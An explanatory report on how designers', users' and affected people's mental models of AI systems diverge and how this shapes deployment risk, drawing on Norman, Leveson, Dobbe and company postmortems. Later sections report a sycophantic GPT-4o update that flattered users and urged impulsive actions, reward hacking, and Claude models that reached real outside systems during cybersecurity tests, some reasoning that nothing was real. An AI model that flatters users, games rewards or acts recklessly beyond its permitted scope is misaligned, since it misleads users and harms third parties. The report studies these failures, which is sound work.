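# The gap between designers' and users' mental models of AI systems, and what it does to deployment risk

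## What are the designer's model, the user's model and the actual system?

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. The designer's model is the picture held by the people who specify, train and test an AI system. The user's model is the picture a user forms from instructions, the system's appearance, hearsay and experience. Either can differ from the actual system, which is the system as it runs in deployment, with its current settings, latest update and surroundings. Design researchers and safety engineers had studied such mismatches in household appliances, industrial plants and aircraft for decades before AI came into general use, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

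Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a partner, for example, presumably hopes for the kind of advice a sensible friend would give. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. OpenAI published it after a failed update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The new version, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, was markedly sycophantic. Its answers flattered people, but they also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

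In OpenAI's tests of the update, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison trial seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But no launch test tracked sycophancy, and the safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff also tested how their models answered questions about suicide and health, so their picture of users included more than attackers, but it barely covered ordinary people who mistake agreement for advice. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI partly blamed paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company began restoring the old version on 28 April.

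### The system image

Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), the usual starting point on this subject, defines a conceptual model as an explanation, usually highly simplified, of how something works. A mental model is the conceptual model in a particular person's head. It need not be complete or even accurate as long as it is useful. For example, a computer contains no physical folders, but people who think of their documents as being in folders can still find them. Problems arise when an assumption behind the simplification fails. Someone who thinks a document is stored on their laptop, when it is actually on a distant server, has no trouble until the connection drops. The text is then still on the screen but will not save, and nothing in their mental model explains why.

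Users cannot ask the designer how a device works, so they rely on its appearance, what they remember of similar devices, what salespeople and advertisements told them, and the website and manual. Norman calls this combined information the system image. He draws the designer, the product with its system image, and the user as corners of a triangle, with no direct line between designer and user. Designers expect users to end up with the designers' own model, but only the system image can convey it to them.

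His best-known illustration is a refrigerator he used to own. It had two compartments and two controls, labeled "freezer" and "refrigerator", so anyone would assume that each control cooled its own compartment. But the refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either one changed the temperature in both. Because the manual advised waiting 24 hours after each adjustment, an owner with the wrong model who wanted to warm the freezer a little without affecting the fresh food could go on adjusting for weeks.

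Essence of Software's *Conceptual models*, an online commentary on this account, objects that the false picture is not what makes the refrigerator hard to use. Relabelling the knobs "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio" would make the system image roughly true, but the temperature would be no easier to set. On this reading, Norman takes the underlying mechanism largely for granted and works only on the interface. That is a little unfair, because he concedes that he could not set the temperature accurately even when he was convinced he knew the correct model, and he sketches a better mechanism with sensors and a motorised valve. The objection does expose an assumption, though. Norman's essay *Design as Communication*, which traces the triangle back to a 1986 book, holds that people must share the designer's mental model to use a product successfully, which is good advice only if that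 model is right.

### Where the designer is wrong too

*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, includes a diagram of the designer's model, the operator's model and the actual system. Leveson uses "operator" for the user, typically someone at the controls of a plant or an aircraft. The two models and the system can all differ from one another, which she considers natural rather than a sign of carelessness.

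Designers form their model before the system exists, so they have to work with ideals or averages. In Leveson's example, the designer's model contains a valve with an average closure time, but real valves vary because of differences in manufacture and materials. Suppose the average is two seconds, and the designer writes a procedure in which the operator waits two seconds before the next step. If closure times spread evenly around the average, about half the valves will still be partly open when the operator acts, even though no part has failed and the operator has followed the procedure.

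Test results for AI systems are often averages too, and an average can rise while some users get worse answers. The comparison trial of the April update relied on aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and OpenAI later concluded that these did not show the model's sycophancy in enough detail.

Operators form their model of the system from formal training and from experience. The organisation bases the training on the designer's model, so mistakes in that model can pass directly into the operator's. Experience comes from the actual system, which may have differed from the design from the start and keeps changing afterwards. Organisations revise their procedures and training, but Leveson notes that the revisions always lag behind the changes and that idealised procedures leave out the time pressure operators work under.

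Operators therefore have to test their models against reality, because they have no other reliable way to learn that the system has changed. Leveson accepts that people must occasionally cross the limits of safe behaviour to learn where those limits now lie. In manual work, a skilled person learns how fast is too fast by making small errors. In supervisory work, an operator facing a situation that no procedure covers may try an action to check a guess about what is going on. If the guess is wrong and an accident follows, investigators may well record the trial as a blunder, which is one of Leveson's reasons for distrusting verdicts of operator error. Highly automated designs can remove the chance to experiment altogether. The operator's model then becomes outdated, the operator makes a mistake, and the designers respond by adding more automation.

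People who use a consumer chatbot have usually had no formal training in it. In the diagram, Norman's system image takes the place of that training, and users have to learn the rest from experience.

Sometimes the user's model is the better one. Users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained in the spring of 2026 that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that the company had made itself:

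- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program appear frozen.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, and the assistant came to seem forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which in combination with other changes hurt the quality of the code.

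By 20 April the company had reversed or fixed all three. At first, neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations had reproduced the problems. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. The designers missed it partly because they were not looking at quite the same system as the users. An experiment running only on internal servers and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since committed to having more of its staff use the exact public version. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar case in August and September 2025, when persistent user reports led the company to three infrastructure bugs.

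Both times, the users were right about the behaviour but could not see its cause. The company found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

Leveson also does not conclude that the person at the controls should always have the last word. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing, but she thinks this works because the sailor's decision can only lead towards a safe state and because there is usually little other traffic. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy city airport may be right about the danger ahead and still come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, because the pilot's model does not include that runway.

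### Developers, deployers, users and affected people

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, adapts Leveson's diagram to AI and adds the people who are affected by a system but neither build nor operate it. He argues that as automation spreads through public services, these people also form mental models of how a system behaves and of how to depend on it and deal with it. He wants designers, operators and affected people to compare and update their models periodically.

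Dobbe's Dutch examples show how little affected people may know about a system. The government's SyRI system produced risk profiles of people to detect benefit and tax fraud. A court in The Hague ruled it unlawful in 2020, finding that the legislation gave no information about which facts could justify a conclusion of increased risk. The households concerned therefore had hardly any system image. In the childcare benefits scandal, where the authorities also used a risk-classification system, they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the designers' model was incomplete too, because it left out what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health.

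This report distinguishes four roles, which can be illustrated by a hospital that buys a program for sorting emergency patients by urgency. The software firm that designed, trained and tested the program is the developer. The hospital, which puts it into use for its staff, is the deployer. The nurse at the desk is the user. The patient is an affected person, who need not interact with the system at all, according to *Appendix A* from NIST, the US standards institute. One organisation can fill two roles. OpenAI, for example, both develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public. When the developer and deployer are separate, the deployer's knowledge of the system is partly second-hand. NIST warns that bought-in technology may be opaque, and that the supplier may tolerate more or less risk than the organisation using it. It also describes end users as ranging from AI experts to people new to technology,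 so "the user's model" covers many different models.

The EU's AI Act divides the roles in much the same way but uses different terms. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the "provider" is roughly the developer, and a person who uses AI privately at home is not a deployer. The Act's "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain, whereas Leveson uses the word for the person at the controls.

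### Hazard, risk and intended use

Dobbe, following Leveson, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when combined with worst-case surrounding conditions. A chatbot that endorses whatever its user proposes is in such a state. Whether a loss follows depends on the user, and the worst case would be someone about to make a rash decision. The definition separates the system's state from the user's circumstances. Designers cannot control the state of a user's marriage, but they can try to ensure that the system never enters the hazardous state. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), builds on this definition.

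Deployment risk is the likelihood and severity of harm once people use the system in real conditions. The AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. A hazard can therefore pose little risk, for instance when a sycophantic model is used only by a handful of testers who know it is sycophantic. The risk is far higher when the public asks the same model for advice.

Intended use means the purpose, users and conditions for which the developer designed and tested the system. The nearest term in the European Commission's text is "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials. Much of this material is also part of what Norman calls the system image. A boastful advertisement can therefore both broaden the use that the law attributes to the developer and raise the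 customer's expectations.

Unintended use is any use outside the intended one, whether innocent, careless or malicious. Some of it is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which a developer can be expected to anticipate from ordinary human behaviour. Such misuse requires no bad intent. A busy nurse, for example, might rely on the sorting program for a kind of patient it was never meant for. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act left these definitions unchanged but extended the role of foreseeability. It bans the marketing of systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans the marketing of systems whose design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the safeguards against them are inadequate.

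Intended use is hardest to define for general-purpose systems. A question about a failing marriage falls within ChatGPT's intended use if that means whatever people may type into it, but in April 2025 it fell at best partly within what the developer had designed and tested for. OpenAI had tested answers about suicide and health, but had no launch test for a model that agreed too readily.

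## Why does a deployed AI system depart from what its designers expected?

There are five main reasons. The designers may have left something out of the requirements, trained the system to optimize an imperfect measure of what they wanted, tested it on inputs unlike those it later receives, chosen between models they could not tell apart by testing, or changed the system after testing it. Several of these can contribute to the same failure, as they did in OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025 and a series of incidents at Anthropic in 2026.

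### Incomplete requirements

Leveson traces nearly all the serious software accidents of the two decades before her book to flaws in the requirements, which state what the software must and must not do, rather than to coding errors. She attributes much of this to the division of labour. An autopilot expert, for example, decides how an autopilot should work and explains it to a software engineer who lacks that expertise, and some of what the expert knows never reaches the program.

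The requirements for the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999, did not state that the sensors in its landing legs could produce false signals, or that the software should ignore those sensors until the craft was within forty metres of the ground. In another of Leveson's cases, an F-18 fighter was lost after it entered an orientation that its engineers had written no code for because they assumed it was impossible. Making such software more reliable would not have helped, because it already did what its programmers had intended.

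Leveson's "nearly all" is her own interpretation of the accident record. Her strongest quantitative evidence is a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found in tests of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose mostly from gaps between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The study supports her claim, but it covers only two spacecraft and examines errors caught in testing rather than accidents.

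Complete requirements are even harder to write for a general-purpose AI model. Leveson uses Matt Jaffe's definition, under which requirements are complete if they suffice to distinguish the desired behaviour from that of any undesired program that someone might design instead. This standard is demanding for landing software, but engineers can at least list the sensors and the range of readings from each. A language model accepts any text, and the right answer often depends on who is asking and why, so no list of rules is likely to rule out every undesirable model.

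Leveson also describes a "curse of flexibility". The strength of materials limits how complicated a bridge can be, but only human understanding limits software, and people can easily write programs whose behaviour they cannot predict under all conditions. Dobbe thinks this problem is so severe in large language models that he calls them unsafe by design. He wrote that in January 2022, before OpenAI or Anthropic had published a detailed account of the behaviour they wanted from their models.

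### Behaviour documents as written designer's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since done so. According to Alan Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, no other developer clearly had when he wrote it. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude, its family of models. Each puts the designers' mental model in writing, so it can be compared with the system.

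The Model Spec combines hard rules, which neither users nor businesses building on the model can override, with defaults that they can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims the text between the present and three months ahead. Parts of it therefore describe a model that does not exist yet, just as Leveson's designers form their picture before anyone has built the plant. The text also goes out of date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise a revision of 18 August 2026 that removed guidance meant for an older type of model and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

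Anthropic's new constitution, published in January 2026, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic argues that rules can work badly in unanticipated situations, and that a model that has learned the reasons should cope better. This is in effect an answer to the problem of incomplete requirements. Whether it works depends on training, and Anthropic asks readers to keep in mind the "gap between intention and reality".

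OpenAI also expects its models to fall short of its Model Spec, and treats the document partly as a target. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), from OpenAI, measures the shortfall with 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the text-only parts. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of the improvement arises only because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules. An earlier audit, *SpecEval* (2025), tested models from several companies against those companies' own documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time.

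In a third, harsher audit, Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, report that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints they tested from the Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's constitution. They tested each rule with four prompts, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure, whereas Guo and Wolfe used simple everyday situations and averaged over the whole document. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. Models tend to follow such rules most reliably, so leaving them out makes compliance look worse.

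Compliance scores also depend on which model does the grading. Rhodes and Singer used a Claude model, then had models from two other companies grade the same answers. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but one model's overall compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores. After adjusting for how hard each document is to follow, Rhodes and Singer could not show that models follow their own maker's document any better than a rival's.

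Deployers have requirements of their own, and existing regulation often gives them little they can apply directly to a model's answers. Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and asked a panel of AI models which of them an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response or action. By majority vote, 68% of the obligations in the two developers' documents qualified, but only 25% of those in financial conduct rules. Conduct rules mostly bind firms, so a bank that offers customers a chatbot has to work out what those rules mean for the chatbot's answers. Requirements can be lost in this additional step.

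### Training on a measurable stand-in

Even a perfect description of how a language model should behave would not make it behave that way. Programmers write the instructions in landing software directly, but a language model learns its behaviour from examples and scores. No one can write a formula for good advice, so developers score what they can measure instead.

OpenAI says it first trains the models in ChatGPT on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect things like whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

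The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone describes a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from user ratings gives the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins 7.6 to 6.3. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intended it.

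OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment isolating the new signal's effect. The update also changed memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it found no evidence that memory generally does so.

The tests before launch had much the same blind spot as the training. If training has taught a model to win approval, a comparison trial that measures approval will tend to make it look like an improvement. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly check for it, and some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. The expert testers who had doubts were judging the model by a different standard, but they could not point to a failed test. OpenAI relied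 on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so this was not the kind of missing requirement Leveson describes. Training did not sufficiently enforce the rule, and no launch test checked whether the model followed it.

OpenAI expected the new model to be a fairly subtle update, so it did not proactively announce the release, and the release notes gave too little information about the changes. Two days after the rollout finished, the company could tell that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed ChatGPT's instructions to limit the damage until it could restore the old version. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the trial results look good.

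A training task can also have a loophole that lets a model earn the reward without doing what the designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The habit may then carry over to other settings. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then put it through a simulated cybersecurity incident. The model attacked an outside company's simulated systems in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models in the same test did so.

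### Distribution shift

A model can do well on its tests and still do badly in use because the inputs are different. The usual way to state this starts with the average error, or risk. Let *P* be the distribution of cases, each consisting of an input *x* and a correct answer *y*. Let *f* be the system, and let the loss ℓ measure how bad its answer is. The risk is then the expected loss:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

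A test estimates this quantity for the test distribution. The people who use the system face the risk under the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs it receives in use. Distribution shift means that the two distributions differ:

$$P_{\text{test}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

If every case belongs to one group *g*, the overall risk is an average of the groups' risks, weighted by how common each group is:

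$$R_P(f) = \sum_g P(g)\,R_g(f)$$

Suppose a program for sorting emergency patients misjudges 2% of adults and 30% of children, and children make up 5% of the test records. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%, which might look low enough to justify buying the program. If a second hospital, where 40% of emergency patients are children, then installs it, the error rate there is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30%, or 13.2%, even though the program has not changed.

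Even in a hospital with the same mix of patients as the test, the program misjudges almost a third of the children, and the nurse can't tell this from the overall error rate of 3.4%. Reporting the error rate for each group would reveal the problem, but only if the developer had thought to treat children as a separate group.

In this example only the mix of patients changes. The right answer for a given input can also change, for instance when a new disease makes a previously harmless combination of symptoms dangerous. The error rates within the groups then change too, so the old figures are of little use. The hardest case is unseen data, meaning inputs of a kind that neither training nor testing covered. The test average doesn't reflect how well the system handles these inputs, because the test included none of them.

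The compliance figures published by Guo and Wolfe are averages that do not weight prompts by importance or by how often similar situations occur in real use. For this reason, they advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The rate of compliance in ChatGPT could therefore be much higher or much lower than a score of 89%.

OpenAI notes that no training process can cover everything, because some situations appear only when a system has many users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users around the time of the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI. With that many users, a situation that arises for one user in a million each week would come up about 500 times a week. If the same situation arose in one prompt in a million, a test of 596 randomly drawn prompts would have about a 0.06% chance of including it even once.

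Test conversations can also be too short. Chan points out that evaluations may miss extremely long periods of use, which can weaken a model's safeguards. A developer who tests only short exchanges learns little about how the model will behave with a user who has been talking to it for weeks.

### Underspecification

Distribution shift concerns the inputs, but problems can also arise when developers choose a model, if several models pass the same tests for different reasons. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, drew attention to this in 2020 under the name underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use.

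Researchers trained the same kinds of model repeatedly, changing little more than the random numbers used to start training. The resulting models had almost identical scores on ordinary test data, so a developer could not have used those scores to choose between them. But their performance differed on harder tests. Image classifiers, for example, differed in how well they coped with pixelated photographs, and models for detecting eye disease differed on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

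A deployed AI system departs from what its designers expected because the training data usually contains more than one pattern that leads to the right answers. A model that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass they stand on will do equally well on photographs of cows in fields. The difference appears only when the cow is somewhere else, such as on a beach. OpenAI explains some departures from the Model Spec in much the same way, saying that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation.

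Anthropic faced a related problem in choosing the final version of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models of 2026. The company reports that it trained two versions. One was trained with exercises in respecting boundaries, such as tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these exercises and was penalized for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so the company chose it.

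Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. It later tested models for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with a wider range of boundary exercises averaged about 2.8. The case resembles D'Amour's only loosely, since the two candidates had different training rather than just different random numbers. But in both cases, the tests available at the time did not clearly separate the candidates on something that turned out to matter. Anthropic therefore chose between its two on usability.

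### Changes after testing

A developer may understand the model it tested well and still be wrong about the product. OpenAI's Model Spec covers only the model, as the company acknowledges, but people use a system that also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and other layers, and tools such as web search extend what it can do. Even ten on/off settings that users or deployers can change independently give 1,024 possible configurations, and a developer is unlikely to test them all.

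The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, can change the model's behaviour without retraining. OpenAI used it to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours, but it can do harm just as quickly. Chan attributes the antisemitic comments that xAI's chatbot Grok frequently made in July 2025 to an unauthorised change in its system prompt. The 20 August 2025 version of xAI's risk management framework still described no measures to prevent such changes.

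Deployers write instructions too, and users often cannot see them. In one test conversation from Guo and Wolfe's collection, a business has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. Under the Model Spec, the model should write one haiku because the business's instruction takes priority. That is what its designers wanted, but the user would reasonably conclude that the model had miscounted.

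Updates add to the problem because developers often test changes separately before combining them. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each of which could combine many small adjustments. It evaluates the combined model before launch, but that was not enough in April 2025. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep its answers short is another example.

### A test environment that was not closed

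The designers can also be wrong about where the system is running. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems.

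In the tests, a model tried to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. However, the environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this until Anthropic's review. Anthropic also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise, which would have been harmless in a closed environment. Anthropic thinks that stating this clearly might well have prevented the incidents, which makes this partly a requirements flaw too.

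The first review missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had received false information about their surroundings, and their written reasoning often described the real internet as simulated. Anthropic revised this view in September, after further experiments. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and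 that what Claude had written did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The three models Anthropic examined closely went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model investigated whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped once it realised the mistake. It stopped partly by luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from around that point.

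The designers had therefore been wrong about both the environment and how the models would respond if it differed from what the models had been told. Earlier tests had given the designers little chance to discover the second mistake, because Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. In distribution-shift terms, such an exercise was unseen data.

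Training may be one reason a deployed model behaves unexpectedly. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. Anthropic suspects that this biases its models towards assuming the same whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning runs, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. These runs were in fact simulated, but that did not make the behaviour acceptable. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause, and the behaviour became rarer as training went on.

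Anthropic does not expect the same behaviour in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The tests also ran without the safeguards that the company adds to its public models, and Anthropic found that its current safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate. This is important because the developer has so far been the main judge of its own models.

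The company has since added a simulated version of the situation to its pre-release tests. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell from these results what they would do on the real internet.

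## How do people form beliefs about what an AI system can do?

Most users don't read a developer's test results, so they guess what an AI system can do from other evidence. They compare it with a person, judge it by how well it writes, pick up claims from advertisements and friends, generalise from the first few things they try, or ask it. These methods work fairly well on people. A colleague who explains a tax rule fluently usually understands it, and one who says she has read a report has usually read it. Neither inference is safe with a language model, and users expect too much of it on some tasks and too little on others.

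### Expecting AI to fail where people fail

A pupil who can solve simultaneous equations can almost certainly add two fractions, so a teacher who sees a pupil fail at fractions learns a lot from it. Human projection is the habit of reasoning about AI in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe it with a simple model. Let $\delta_H$ be a task's difficulty for people and $\delta_A$ its difficulty for the AI. The difficulty that a user attributes to the AI is a mixture of the two:

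$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

The number λ ranges from 0, for someone who does not project human difficulty onto AI at all, to 1, for someone who assumes that problems are exactly as hard for AI as for people. Suppose nine people in ten fail a problem and the AI fails it one time in ten. A user with a λ of 0.5 will expect the AI to fail it half the time.

Projection also affects what users learn from a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong assistant fails 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while a weak assistant fails 20% and 80%. If the user sees a failure on an easy task, the probability that the assistant is weak rises from 50% to 91%, because weak assistants fail easy tasks ten times as often as strong ones. A failure on a hard task raises it only to 67%. This reasoning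 is sound as long as the tasks people find easy are also easy for the assistant. If the failed task was actually hard for the assistant, the user will overestimate the probability that it is weak.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They gave the problems to adults online and measured each problem's difficulty by the share who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. But it missed roughly a fifth of them at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people did not help predict whether the model would solve it.

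In one study, 911 people relied on a problem's difficulty to estimate ChatGPT's chances of solving it. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, overestimating it on the easy ones and underestimating it on the hard ones. Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one further problem. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy, though difficulty mattered less for failures.

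GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its similar accuracy across these problems may not hold for any current model. The experiment's findings about people still matter wherever a model's mistakes don't track how hard people find a problem.

The same researchers ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and young children on the website ParentData. Parents rate most of its answers as highly useful, but it sometimes misreads a question. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install the seat and advice on the best baby food would both be useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

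Dreyfuss and Raux paired real wrong answers that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents either the more reasonable or the less reasonable answers. The less reasonable mistakes reduced belief in the performance of Dewey, a parenting chatbot, by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and trust in it by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second, but these are only about six and fifteen people.

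A mostly accurate chatbot lost potential users because its mistakes were strange. The parents were also more forgiving of mistakes that sounded sensible, even though these were no more useful. This is probably one way fluent language misleads people, since a language model's wrong answers are often well written and on topic.

### Mistakes on easy and hard diagrams

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find that mistakes on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than mistakes on hard ones. They had predicted this difference, which would be expected if people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. In the study, 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of three to seven boxes each and get one, three or five of them wrong. The researchers had planted the errors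 in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents among people who had seen errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen them on complex diagrams, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

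This is weaker evidence against projection than it looks. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but even two extra errors changed the average bid by only 2 or 3 cents, so the experiment could have missed an equally large effect of easy mistakes. Participants also answered questions before and after about how useful they expected AI to be, and, as predicted, mistakes on simple diagrams lowered these expectations significantly more. The mathematics experiment also measured beliefs, and its results were roughly consistent with these. The results on behaviour differ, because Dewey's strange mistakes did change what parents chose.

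Anthis and colleagues suggest an explanation that distinguishes alignment, which is whether a tool's pattern of mistakes matches what the user expected, from clarity, which is how certain the user is about that pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the diagram experiment, the pattern was easy to see because participants watched the tasks in rough order of complexity and then read a summary of the results. Someone who has learned that a tool fails on simple diagrams can still bid for the complex ones. By contrast, a parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food can't predict when that will happen again.

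That account fits both results, but nobody has yet tested it by varying clarity on its own. Alternatively, people may have got used to AI's odd mistakes. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI behaved as predicted, bidding significantly less after five errors if the errors had been on simple diagrams. Heavier consumers of AI news and fiction did not. Dreyfuss and Raux collected their mathematics data in 2023 and 2024, when fewer people had seen a capable model make a silly mistake.

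### One ability for everything

Users who have seen an AI system answer one question use that answer to predict how it will do on the next. Researchers call the rule behind this prediction the human generalization function. If users think of an AI as either clever or not, they will carry a good or bad impression of it from one subject to another.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a score as the result of a contest between ability and difficulty:

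$$x_{ij} = f(a_i - d_j)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the number of questions that person *i* gets right in problem set *j*, $a_i$ is the person's ability, $d_j$ is the difficulty of the set, and *f* turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a score with some random noise. Examiners use the scores to estimate ability. Kelly and colleagues applied the same calculation to people's guesses about the scores of another person or an AI, which gave the ability that the guesser attributed to that person or AI. In a second version, they allowed a separate ability for each topic and estimated how strongly people expected these abilities to be correlated.

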